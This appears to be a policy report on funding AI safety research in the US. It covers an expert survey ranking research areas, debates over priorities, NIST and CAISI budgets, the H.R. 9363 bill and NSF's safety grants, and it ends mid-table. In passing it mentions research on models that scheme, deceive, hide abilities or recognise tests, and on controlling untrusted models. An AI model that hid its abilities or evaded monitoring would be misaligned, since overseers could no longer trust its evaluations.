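O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did produce a ranking. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only areas they knew. For each one, they scored two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI harm costing more than 100 lives or $10 billion.
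- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that at least three people had rated on both scales.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
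| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for persuasion, scheming, deception and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring and overseeing agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why very large networks generalise well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
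| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of the training process | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The exact order means little because so few people rated most areas. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, it would have dropped to joint fourth. Detecting abilities that a model hides, or that nobody has measured, came sixth, and that result is more reliable because sixteen people rated it and they agreed more closely than on any other area.

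Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal for funders, but people tend to think well of their own field, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check for that bias.

The score also hides large differences in importance, since two areas can both get a 5 even if work on one would prevent a hundred times as much harm as work on the other. And a budget of $10 million favours cheap projects. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance and only 2.75 for tractability, but a federal agency could spend far more than $10 million on it. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* found that shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices were the most cost-effective priorities, while the most important ones tended to need large institutions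 or deep technical research.

### Missing evidence in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, make no policy recommendations, but they do name evidence that policymakers lack:

- tests before release that reliably predict what a model will do in use;
- measures of how severe and how common the emerging risks are, and when they might appear;
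- data on how well safeguards work in real conditions, including for small companies;
- checks on whether developers keep their voluntary safety commitments, and what stops them.

Most of this is evidence about AI in use, while most of the survey's top areas concern tests of models. A funder would therefore spend rather differently depending on which document they followed.

### Measurement science first

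In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Kraprayoon (2025) treats evaluation as the core method for studying every aspect of AI behaviour. The argument for funding it first is that, without a trustworthy way to measure results, nobody can tell whether a guardrail, monitor or interpretability tool works.

There is good evidence that poor measurement hides real problems. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so a buyer comparing scores would have missed the difference.

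But a measurement prevents harm only when somebody acts on it, and some tools work without better measurement. The benefits office can make its agent's access to the earnings database read-only today. Researchers can also refine a measure indefinitely. The case for putting measurement first is much stronger when a specific decision depends on the result, such as which supplier's guardrail an agency should buy.

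### Cyber, biological and chemical tests first

In its advice on the Action Plan, METR asked the government to lead the creation of narrow formal standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities, including weapons development, cyberattacks and the ability to work autonomously for long periods. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wanted the government to build its own capacity to evaluate the national security capabilities of American and foreign models.

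The premises are that these harms could be vast and irreversible, and that the government has secret knowledge that companies lack. Both are plausible. Such tests also already influence decisions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The main reason to fill other gaps first is that many organisations already work on this one. Testing for these threats is part of CAISI's mandate, and NSA is to develop its own classified benchmarks. Eleven of the 12 company safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare cover biological or chemical weapons. More public money for ordinary tests might add little. It would add more if it paid for work companies can't easily do alone, such as using classified knowledge to check whether success at a harmless stand-in task predicts success at the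 real one.

### Interpretability, control and robustness first

ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treats these three subjects as central to the Action Plan, although the plan itself doesn't rank them. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a similar case for the first, because people want to use AI in high-stakes work but the most advanced systems are still black boxes. FAS has also urged the government to prioritise interpretable systems when it buys AI. The underlying premise is that behavioural tests will never reveal everything a capable model can hide, so researchers have to understand and control the model itself.

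But the three subjects include research with very different prospects. In the expert survey, control mechanisms for untrusted models scored 4.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, and checking whether interpretability methods work scored 4.38 and 4.00. Tracing individual features and circuits scored only 3.43 and 3.17, and the experts disagreed unusually strongly about it. Defending against jailbreaks scored 3.75 and 3.25. Understanding the mechanisms of a model's reasoning scored 5.00 for importance but 3.50 for tractability.

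Bengio and colleagues found that interpretability was little used in products by late 2025, though Anthropic's newer filters use a simple probe. A programme that needs results in two years should therefore favour control and validation, and treat the deeper work as long-term research that may not succeed. O'Brien, quoted by his employer, IAPS, welcomed the plan's topics but wanted to add others that industry neglects, such as the safety of interactions among many agents.

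### Monitoring and resilience first

The harm a model does depends on who uses it and for what, which is a reason to first fund monitoring of systems in use and efforts to help society cope with failures. Bengio and colleagues don't endorse this view, but they provide much of the evidence for it. They expect safeguards to fail sometimes, and they cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

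For some harms, though, detection comes too late. An epidemic cannot be reversed in the way a wrongly refused benefits claim can. Monitoring also misses open-weight models running on people's own computers. Defences outside the AI system can still help in these cases. For example, the Action Plan would require federally funded research institutions to use DNA-synthesis companies that screen their orders and customers, which makes a biological attack harder whatever model the attacker used. When harm is irreversible, the case for resilience is therefore stronger than the case for monitoring alone.

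### Accountability for present harms first

Somebody who loses a benefit because of an AI system's mistake needs others to discover the pattern, prove it and correct the decisions. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues come close to putting this first, since the auditors they interviewed needed help discovering harms and getting them addressed. But the researchers did not weigh these needs against tests for weapons.

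The lack of attention to this work in expert reports isn't evidence against it. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't rank any area under fairness, accountability, ethics or privacy because too few respondents rated those areas. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to emerging risks, so it left out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered.

AI could also cause enormous harm through means other than weapons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and 272 took part, according to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*. Even assuming pragmatic safeguards, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10 per cent both for weapons and cyberattacks and for inequality and unemployment. This only weakly supports putting accountability first, because preventing catastrophic inequality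 is very different from correcting a wrongly refused claim.

A research grant also can't provide much of what the victims lack. They need a right to see the records, a quick appeal and an authority that can order repayment. Research money would help find small harms spread across thousands of people, which is one important part of the problem.

### Would companies pay for these tools anyway?

The usual argument for public funding is that AI companies underfund these tools because they bring no quick return. Kraprayoon relies on this argument, and Bengio and colleagues describe the market failures behind it. The argument's premises are much more convincing for some tools than for others.

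**Much of the harm falls on outsiders.** This claim is largely right. A claimant is not the developer's customer, and a developer has less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace. It is also unclear how much existing liability law would make the developer pay. Some failures, such as chatbots that give bad customer service, cost companies money directly, and Kraprayoon accepts that companies will fix those.

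**Some of the tools bring a quick return.** A filter that blocks dangerous requests can determine whether a company can sell a model or has to withdraw it, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Anthropic has built several generations of such filters, published how they work and searched its own transcripts for break-ins. By contrast, only two of the 12 company frameworks mentioned above cover unlawful discrimination.

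**Companies spend too little.** Outsiders can't check this against company budgets, because no comparable figures for safety research spending are public. Publications are a poor substitute, since a company can publish a cheap study and keep an expensive one secret. They do show that companies still do safety research. Anthropic began examining its models' internals in 2025 as part of its safety assessments. O'Brien and colleagues consider tests for dangerous capabilities underfunded, though they acknowledge that leading companies already work on them. They also point out that a developer can gain from understating what its model can do, so it may not look very hard for hidden abilities. Independent funding is especially valuable for that search.

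Public funding is only one possible remedy if companies do spend too little on tools for measuring and constraining AI systems. The government could also make companies pay, through a law, stricter liability or a condition in its contracts. Foundations already fund some of the work. By early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had given $25 million for benchmarks that test agents on realistic tasks, and it planned to spend $40 million on a call for safety research in 21 areas.

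Public money can also replace private money. DARPA (2026) wants AI Forge, its programme under the Action Plan, to complement commercial work and make the research less risky, so that companies will invest in it. It will be hard to tell whether companies then invest more than they would have anyway. Stanford HAI, a university institute, argues that federal funding for basic research helped produce modern AI and should continue, including for robustness and interpretability. The history supports funding basic research in general, but universities have an interest in that conclusion because they receive much of the money.

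The market-failure argument is therefore strong for shared tests, research on harm to outsiders and checks that might embarrass a developer, but weak for filters and security work that protect a company's own sales.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

Kraprayoon names three gaps: understanding and predicting the abilities of new models, securing the hardware and infrastructure they run on, and measuring and securing agents that interact. He proposes three steps:

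1. The White House science office and NSF would make these areas official research priorities and publish a yearly survey of progress.
2. DARPA and NSF would lead a consortium with companies and universities. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return they would get early access to the results and keep the commercial rights, while the government could use the results freely for its own purposes.
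3. NSF would run a fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including its grant budget. It would support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and hire other researchers for fixed terms to hand out small, fast grants.

Agencies could start without a new law by moving 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research money to this work, with a fellowship pilot of $5–10 million. That makes the plan unusually easy to try, but the money would come out of other AI research.

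The memo cites expert agreement on its priorities, but Kraprayoon also co-wrote the expert survey, so the memo and the survey are not independent support for the same ranking. The survey suggests that small grants suit evaluation research better than hardware security, where several areas scored high on importance and low on tractability. Kraprayoon suggests other means for the harder projects, such as dedicated research organisations and advance promises to buy a working product. The consortium would give researchers access that private auditors rarely get, but the researchers would then depend on the companies whose models they study.

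### A method for ranking gaps

A funder can make the disagreements explicit by estimating four numbers for each gap:

- **H**, the yearly harm that the gap concerns, in dollars;
- **W**, the weakness of the present tool, measured as the share of that harm that a working tool would prevent and the present one does not;
- **S**, the chance that the research succeeds;
- **P**, the chance that someone else will pay for it anyway.

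The expected yearly benefit of public funding is

H × W × S × (1 − P).

Suppose a funder has $10 million and must choose between two projects that each cost that much. All the numbers are invented. One project would check whether success at harmless laboratory tasks predicts success at making a pathogen. The funder assumes a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that AI helps someone cause an outbreak costing $2 trillion, which makes the expected harm $2 billion a year.

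The other project would develop a cheap way for public offices to notice that an agent's accuracy has dropped. The funder assumes that 50 offices each have one such drop a year, and that each drop lasts 20 weeks and causes 300 extra wrong decisions a week, at $1,000 each. The total cost would be $300 million a year.

| | Biological stand-in tasks | Accuracy monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per year (H) | $2,000 million | $300 million |
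| Weakness of the present tool (W) | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of success (S) | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that others will pay (P) | 50% | 20% |
| Expected benefit per year | **$20 million** | **$48 million** |

Monitoring comes first, although the harm it addresses is less than a sixth as large. Now suppose the funder learns that software companies are already developing similar monitors, and raises the chance that others will pay from 20 to 70 per cent. The expected benefit of the monitoring project falls to

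$300 million × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = $18 million,

and the biological project comes first. The order changes once the chance passes two-thirds. The funder can investigate this number before spending anything, for instance by asking suppliers what they plan to sell.

The probability of an outbreak is much harder to investigate. If the other numbers stay the same, the biological project comes first when that probability is above about 1 in 400 a year. Nobody has the evidence to distinguish 1 in 400 from 1 in 1,000, so two advisers could agree about everything else in the table and still rank the projects in opposite orders.

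The formula needs an adjustment for measurement science, which mostly helps by making other research more likely to succeed. Suppose better measurement would raise the chance of success from 20 to 25 per cent for the biological project and from 40 to 50 per cent for monitoring. That would add $5 million and $12 million to their expected benefits, a total of $17 million. Measurement research would have to help about six similar gaps to match the $48 million expected benefit of monitoring, even if it were certain to succeed.

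Dollar estimates also leave out factors a government may reasonably care about, such as whether a harm is irreversible and whether the victims are poor. A funder who counts the outbreak at three times its dollar cost, because nobody can undo it, values the biological project at $60 million and ranks it first. Stating that weight openly lets others dispute it. If the ranking still depends on a number nobody can estimate, and the projects can work on smaller budgets, it makes sense to split the money, because the first few million dollars spent on a neglected gap usually achieve more than the last few million spent on a crowded one.

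## Funding through NIST

NIST spends little on measuring AI. Its AI budget line for fiscal 2026 was $56 million, about 7 per cent of its laboratory funding. CAISI's share was $10 million according to Congress, or $11 million according to NIST.

### From 2024 to the 2027 stopgap

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Most of the other figures below come from *NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 NIST presentation by Gates and Szakal, and from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Amounts below are in millions of dollars, and a dash marks a figure that the budget summaries don't give.

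| Fiscal year | Stage | NIST total | Laboratory programmes | All AI work | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Enacted | – | – | – | 10 |
| 2025 | Enacted | 1,157.0 | 857.2 | 51.0 | 10 |
| 2026 | President's request | – | about 757 | – | – |
| 2026 | Senate committee bill | 1,600 | – | – | – |
| 2026 | **Enacted** | 1,847.1 | 843.9 | at least 55 | up to 10 |
| 2027 | President's request | 854.0 | 729.2 | 73.0 | 27 or 28 |
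| 2027 | House draft | 1,299.8 | 725.4 | – | – |
| 2027 | Senate committee draft | 1,100 | – | – | – |
| 2027 | **Enacted** | Temporary funding only | | | |

The Senate figure for 2026 is from Friedman (2025), *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*. The 2026 request is the enacted research account minus $492 million, the amount by which Congress exceeded the President's proposal, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

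The two AI figures for 2026 come from the statement that accompanied the spending law. The instruction is to spend at least $55 million on NIST's AI research and measurement science, including up to $10 million for CAISI, so adding the two figures would count CAISI twice. In its budget papers, NIST counts $56 million for AI and $11 million for CAISI, each $1 million more than Congress's figure.

NIST has published two figures for CAISI's funding increase in the 2027 request. Gates and Szakal give an increase of $17 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, while the budget submission gives an increase of $16 million, to $27 million. The difference seems to be an adjustment for inflation. NIST adds $0.9 million to the whole AI line for rising costs and $16.1 million for CAISI's new work, and Gates and Szakal apparently credit both amounts to CAISI. The lower figure is the better guide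 to what CAISI would gain.

Congress has not passed a full-year NIST budget for 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft bill on 12 November, with $1.1 billion for NIST (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, 2026). Neither that summary nor NIST's June table of the House draft gives a separate figure for CAISI, so they don't show whether either chamber accepts the increase.

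The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, has proposed extending it to 19 March 2027. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (8 December 2026), contains full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for NIST. If it passes, NIST will have temporary funding for almost half the fiscal year. A stopgap normally continues the previous year's rate of spending, so CAISI can't count on money for its planned expansion before the spring.

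### How the headlines mislead

Earmarks account for almost all of the 60 per cent rise in NIST's total budget in 2026.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | +60% |
| Earmarks for outside research projects | 0 | 405.3 | |
| Earmarks for outside buildings | 0 | 257.9 | |
| **Total without earmarks** | **1,157.0** | **1,183.9** | **+2.3%** |
| NIST's laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | −1.5% |
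| Programmes for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | +46% |

The 2.3 per cent rise went to NIST's own construction and repairs, which gained $40 million, while funding for its laboratories fell by $13 million. Measuring from 2025 also exaggerates the rise, because Congress funded 2025 with a year-long stopgap that contained no earmarks, as Federal Budget IQ points out. Every earmark in 2026 therefore counts as growth.

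*NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*, an article by the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, mislabels an appropriation as a request. The President had requested far less. The construction projects it lists include a cancer centre at the University of Kansas and a bioscience centre at the University of Louisville. NIST can't spend the money for these projects on testing AI.

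The same earmarks exaggerate the cut proposed for 2027. The President's request is $993 million (54 per cent) below the 2026 total, but two-thirds of that difference is earmarks that the request doesn't repeat. Another $175 million comes from ending a programme that advises small manufacturers. The laboratories would still face a severe cut of $115 million, or 14 per cent.

The Senate draft would give NIST $1.1 billion, which is 40 per cent below its 2026 total but only about 7 per cent below that total without earmarks. The Senate summary doesn't show how much of the $1.1 billion is for earmarks, so it's unclear from the summary how NIST's own research would fare.

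### More for CAISI, less for the laboratories

AI is the only research line that would grow in the 2027 request. After adjusting for inflation, NIST would cut quantum science by 32 per cent, biotechnology by 35 per cent, its basic work on measurement by 21 per cent, and cybersecurity and privacy by 5 per cent. None of these cuts would eliminate any staff positions. In quantum science and biotechnology, NIST would spend less on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment.

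The proposed cut could also hurt AI evaluation. CAISI is supposed to test whether models help people make biological weapons, and NIST's biologists are an obvious source of advice on which laboratory tasks make a fair test. The biologists would keep their jobs but have a third less money. Supporters of the request can fairly argue that AI is changing much faster than most of what NIST measures, and that CAISI's budget has been flat for three years.

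The request would use the extra $16 million in two ways:

- **$11 million for rapid testing** of American and foreign systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security;
- **$5 million for research and for publishing evaluations** of advanced models, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

It would create 34 posts, including 19 for AI research scientists, engineers, evaluation scientists and similar specialists, and two for experts in offensive cyber operations. Pay and benefits are only $5.1 million in the first year because NIST expects the posts to be empty for a quarter of that year. The largest other items are research contracts ($3.0 million), outside services ($2.1 million), communications and utilities ($1.9 million) and equipment ($1.8 million). A full year of pay and benefits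 for all 34 people would cost about $1.7 million more, so the same budget would leave less for everything else in 2028.

NIST measures success by the number of rapid evaluation reports it publishes. With the funding increase, it aims to publish eight in 2027, ten in 2028 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four, four and five without it. The increase would therefore fund four more reports in the first year at about $4 million each, though this overstates the cost of a report because the money also pays for unpublished tests and reusable equipment. The number of reports is also a poor measure of their value. CAISI could meet the 2027 target with eight quick comparisons of Chinese and American models without learning anything new about how well benchmarks predict performance at work.

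It could also miss the target for reasons unrelated to money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. That description is too broad, because CAISI helped publish the October practices on AI incidents. But if officials won't release model assessments, a bigger budget will not produce eight public reports.

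### Money provided and money committed

NIST's commitments for AI have differed a lot from its appropriations. In 2025, Congress provided $51.0 million for the AI budget line and NIST committed $38.2 million. For 2026, NIST planned in its budget submission to commit $70.0 million, $14.0 million more than the new appropriation. It had money left over from earlier years that could cover the difference.

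| AI line, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Commitments | 38.2 | 70.0 (planned) | 73.0 (planned) |
| Authorised posts | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalent staff | 67 | 82 | 111 |

The request for 2027 is for 30 per cent more new money than in 2026, but commitments would grow by only 4 per cent if NIST carried out its 2026 plan. The growth in commitments is the better guide to how much more AI measurement the country will get. It could exceed 4 per cent if NIST again has money left over, because the 2027 plan assumes that it won't.

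A staff shortage may be one reason NIST spent less than it could have in 2025. It had 81 AI posts but only enough people to fill 67 of them for the whole year. Adding 34 posts won't help much if NIST can't fill them.

### What the money has bought

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and NIST has issued draft guidance on benchmarks, monitoring and uplift studies. That is a lot of work for an organisation with about $10 million a year. The $45 million that NIST spends on AI outside CAISI is harder to assess because the budget submission describes it in general terms, as guidelines, benchmarks and standards for the performance, reliability and security of AI systems.

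NIST also funds outside organisations. In September 2024 it awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint research centre on testing and evaluating AI. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two centres run by MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the government. One of the two works on using AI to make American factories more productive, and the other on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

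All of this counts as AI spending, but only some of it helps anyone measure an AI system.

| Spending | Amount | Measuring AI or applying it? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | up to $10 million in 2026 | Measuring |
| Carnegie Mellon centre | $6 million | Measuring |
| MITRE centres | $20 million | Mostly applying, with some evaluation |
| Planned institute on AI for resilient manufacturing | Part of the $37 million requested for Manufacturing USA in 2027 | Applying |
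| Transfer from GSA for computer systems | $4.3 million in 2025 | Unclear |

The first three rows total $36 million, but this is not a federal budget for testing AI, because the awards date from different years and more than half of the money is for centres that mostly apply AI. An AI system that predicts when a machine tool will break may be very useful to a factory, but it doesn't help a benefits office find out whether its agent treats claimants fairly. The MITRE award alone is twice CAISI's maximum for 2026.

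Some applied work also produces measurements. For instance, to find out whether AI makes a factory more productive, MITRE would have to compare output with and without it, which is an uplift study. If NIST required the centres to publish such comparisons, part of the $20 million would help fill a gap left by CAISI's tests of advanced models.

The last row concerns the Technology Modernization Fund, which GSA administers. The fund pays for updates to federal computer systems and has also supported NIST. NIST's accounts for 2025 list the $4.3 million from GSA under "IT modernization" without naming a project, so the entry isn't evidence of spending on AI tests. The accounts show no further transfer of this kind in 2026 or 2027, and a one-time payment can't fund evaluators' salaries over the long term.

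### How much CAISI needs

Almost everyone who has commented on CAISI's budget thinks it is too small. In April 2026, 26 organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to ask for more money for NIST and CAISI, without naming an amount (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). The signatories included Carnegie Mellon, which already had a NIST award. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for CAISI, according to ABC News. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources".

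Estimates that CAISI is underfunded by $10 million to $70 million match simple comparisons with a bill in Congress and with the UK's AISI. Two other yardsticks give different results.

| Yardstick | Budget it implies | Gap from $10 million | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million | $10 million | The bill's figure reflects what the work costs |
| President's 2027 request | $27 million | $17 million | CAISI can fill 34 new posts |
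| UK AISI's budget | about $80 million | about $70 million | CAISI should do the same work |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate | about $100 million | about $90 million | CAISI's duties will keep growing |

The first assumption is the weakest. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill, called its $20 million "insufficient". The President's request for CAISI is also more than $20 million, so anyone who uses the bill as a measure of need would conclude that the White House is asking for too much.

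The Associated Press story puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. This shows what a government can spend on such a body, but the two have different jobs. AISI funds outside researchers and studies why models misbehave, and CAISI's official list of duties includes neither. CAISI can also get help from NSA and the Energy Department that isn't counted in its budget. On the other hand, American AI specialists are expensive, and CAISI is expected to assess Chinese models as well as American ones. The comparison supports a larger budget for CAISI but doesn't show that $80 million is the right amount.

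No costing has been published for Obernolte's $100 million. He acknowledged in June that nobody could yet say precisely what the centre's work would cost. The 2027 request includes $16.1 million for 34 posts and the equipment and contracts that go with them, or about $470,000 per post. At that rough rate, $100 million would support about 210 people, more than twice the number of posts in NIST's entire AI programme in 2026. CAISI could not hire that many quickly, but it might be able to use the money if more of it went on computing, large uplift studies or work by outside laboratories, which cost a lot but need few federal employees.

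Pay is a separate problem. The request budgets $143,913 or $169,279 a year for each technical post, and Kratsios told the hearing that people with these skills could easily earn more at private companies. He wants specialists to serve limited "tours of duty" at CAISI. That would bring in current expertise, but people who expect to return to an AI developer may hesitate to publish harsh findings about one. CAISI would need strict rules on which companies these specialists could test.

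Unstable leadership also makes hiring harder. CAISI's director was hired and dismissed within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring CAISI more money, while critics fear it could lead officials to soften or suppress findings. A funder should therefore not assume that a bigger budget will increase independent testing.

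The evidence is good enough to support the President's request for $27 million, which at least comes with a list of staff positions and uses. Before approving anything near $100 million, Congress should ask for a plan showing how many evaluations CAISI would run, what they would cost and who would carry them out.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

CAISI has no law of its own, so a Commerce Secretary can rename it or change its duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9363, would establish it by statute as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June with support from both parties. As introduced, it would:

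- keep the centre inside NIST, though the Commerce Secretary could study moving it or making it a separate agency;
- have it evaluate advanced American and foreign models, improve security against attacks such as jailbreaks, and make voluntary testing agreements with developers;
- have it support voluntary standards, including for interpretability and robustness, which CAISI's present mandate doesn't mention;
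- let it hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules, with pay as high as the vice president's salary;
- authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032;
- end the centre's legal basis five years after the bill becomes law.

The special pay would help with recruitment, but only for 15 people. If the bill became law in early 2027, the centre's legal basis would expire in early 2032, months before the last year of authorised funding ends.

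The bill gives the centre no power to regulate or to demand a model. Anything a developer shares would be exempt from public records requests, and no government could use it to regulate that developer's related activities. Developers would have less to fear from cooperating, but a state that learned of a dangerous flaw this way could not act on the information. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so the bill would do little to resolve the dispute over unpublished assessments.

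On 25 June the House science committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. According to the committee's record, members gave CAISI additional work on standards for AI agents, on explainability and interpretability, and on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Obernolte proposed raising the authorisation to $100 million and lifting the limit on expert hires, but withdrew both amendments, leaving the funding for later. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured a higher figure but did not want funding to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million.

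It also approved several related bills. One would have NIST set up a voluntary national database of AI flaws and failures, which could fill part of the gap in incident reporting. Another would have NIST develop templates for documenting models.

The American Institute of Physics bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no step after the committee's approval. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and supporters would have to start again. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to Dille (2026), *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. That change may not hurt the proposal, since the vote was unanimous and Lofgren wants more money.

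Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also included CAISI in a much broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call reports that it would override many state AI laws. The separate bill looks easier to pass, because overriding state laws has many opponents and few openly oppose CAISI. Even if that bill passes, it will only authorise the $20 million a year, and CAISI will still depend on what Congress appropriates each year.

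## Funding through the National Science Foundation

NSF mostly pays outside researchers to pursue their own ideas, whereas NIST employs its own scientists to develop measuring tools. NSF publishes a call, university teams propose projects, and other researchers review the proposals for intellectual merit and wider benefits. NSF can choose the subject of a call, but it funds a tool only if a team proposes to build it and reviewers rate the proposal highly. A mission agency, by contrast, can decide that it needs a tool and hire someone to make it.

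This works well for problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as models that recognise a test, because officials couldn't specify the solution in advance. It works badly for routine work, such as designing the common log format that would help the benefits office, because few academics would propose it and reviewers would probably prefer something more original.

### The 2023 call for safety research

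In February 2023 NSF opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES). A learning-enabled system is one with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car or a medical device. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), advertised $20 million, split equally between fiscal 2023 and 2024. NSF planned about nine awards a year, up to five of at most $800,000 each and up to four of at most $1.5 million each.

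NSF ran the programme with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures foundation. The partnership followed a year of negotiation, according to the forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. The advertised $20 million probably includes this grant, in which case at most $15 million was federal money.

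Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold and show how they would check it. NSF ruled out projects that made a system safer only by making it more accurate, as well as research on defending systems against adversaries. A team could have applied for funding to detect claims unlike any the benefits agent had seen before, but not to stop a fraudster from hiding instructions in a letter.

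### What NSF awarded

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February 2023 | NSF publishes the call |
| 26 May 2023 | First deadline |
| Late 2023 | $10.9 million for 11 projects |
| 16 January 2024 | Second deadline |
| 15 February 2024 | Listed archive date of the call |
| September 2024 | University of Illinois reports a second-round award |
| 30 September 2027 | End date of a second-round award to George Mason University |

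The first round was slightly larger than planned. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, averaging just under $1 million each. Two of the grants went to a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*).

The second round is harder to total. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports $800,000 for the University of Illinois. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports $400,000 for work on safer autonomous machines. The George Mason award is for testing and repairing self-driving software, according to a project list on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems.

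The first round and the two second-round awards with known amounts come to $12.1 million. The true total is higher, because this sum leaves out the George Mason award and the shares of Georgia Tech's partners. If NSF stayed within the advertised $20 million, the second round cost at most $9.1 million.

Award records can be misleading because universities that collaborate on a project can each have their own award number. Counting records therefore overstates the number of projects, and a single university's amount understates the project's cost. GrantEngine, a site that copies NSF records, also lists an award of up to $400,000, running to July 2027, that credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy. Its number begins with 26, which suggests that NSF issued it in 2026, two years after the last deadline. It may be an older project that moved to a new university with its lead researcher, in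 which case adding it to the total could count the same money twice.

NSF now lists the programme as archived, but this is not evidence that anyone cancelled it. The call covered only two fiscal years, and HigherGov (2023), a database of government funding, gave an archive date 30 days after the second deadline and almost a year before the change of administration. Archiving left existing grants running but closed SLES to new applicants and made follow-up work harder to fund. The Illinois team, which told Adams that it planned to ask NSF for extended support, would now have to compete for it under a different programme.

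### Which tools the projects serve

Based on NSF's summaries, the 11 first-round projects can be roughly classified by main tool. A guarantee here is a mathematical argument that a system will stay within stated limits under stated conditions.

| Main tool | Projects | Lead universities |
|---|---|---|
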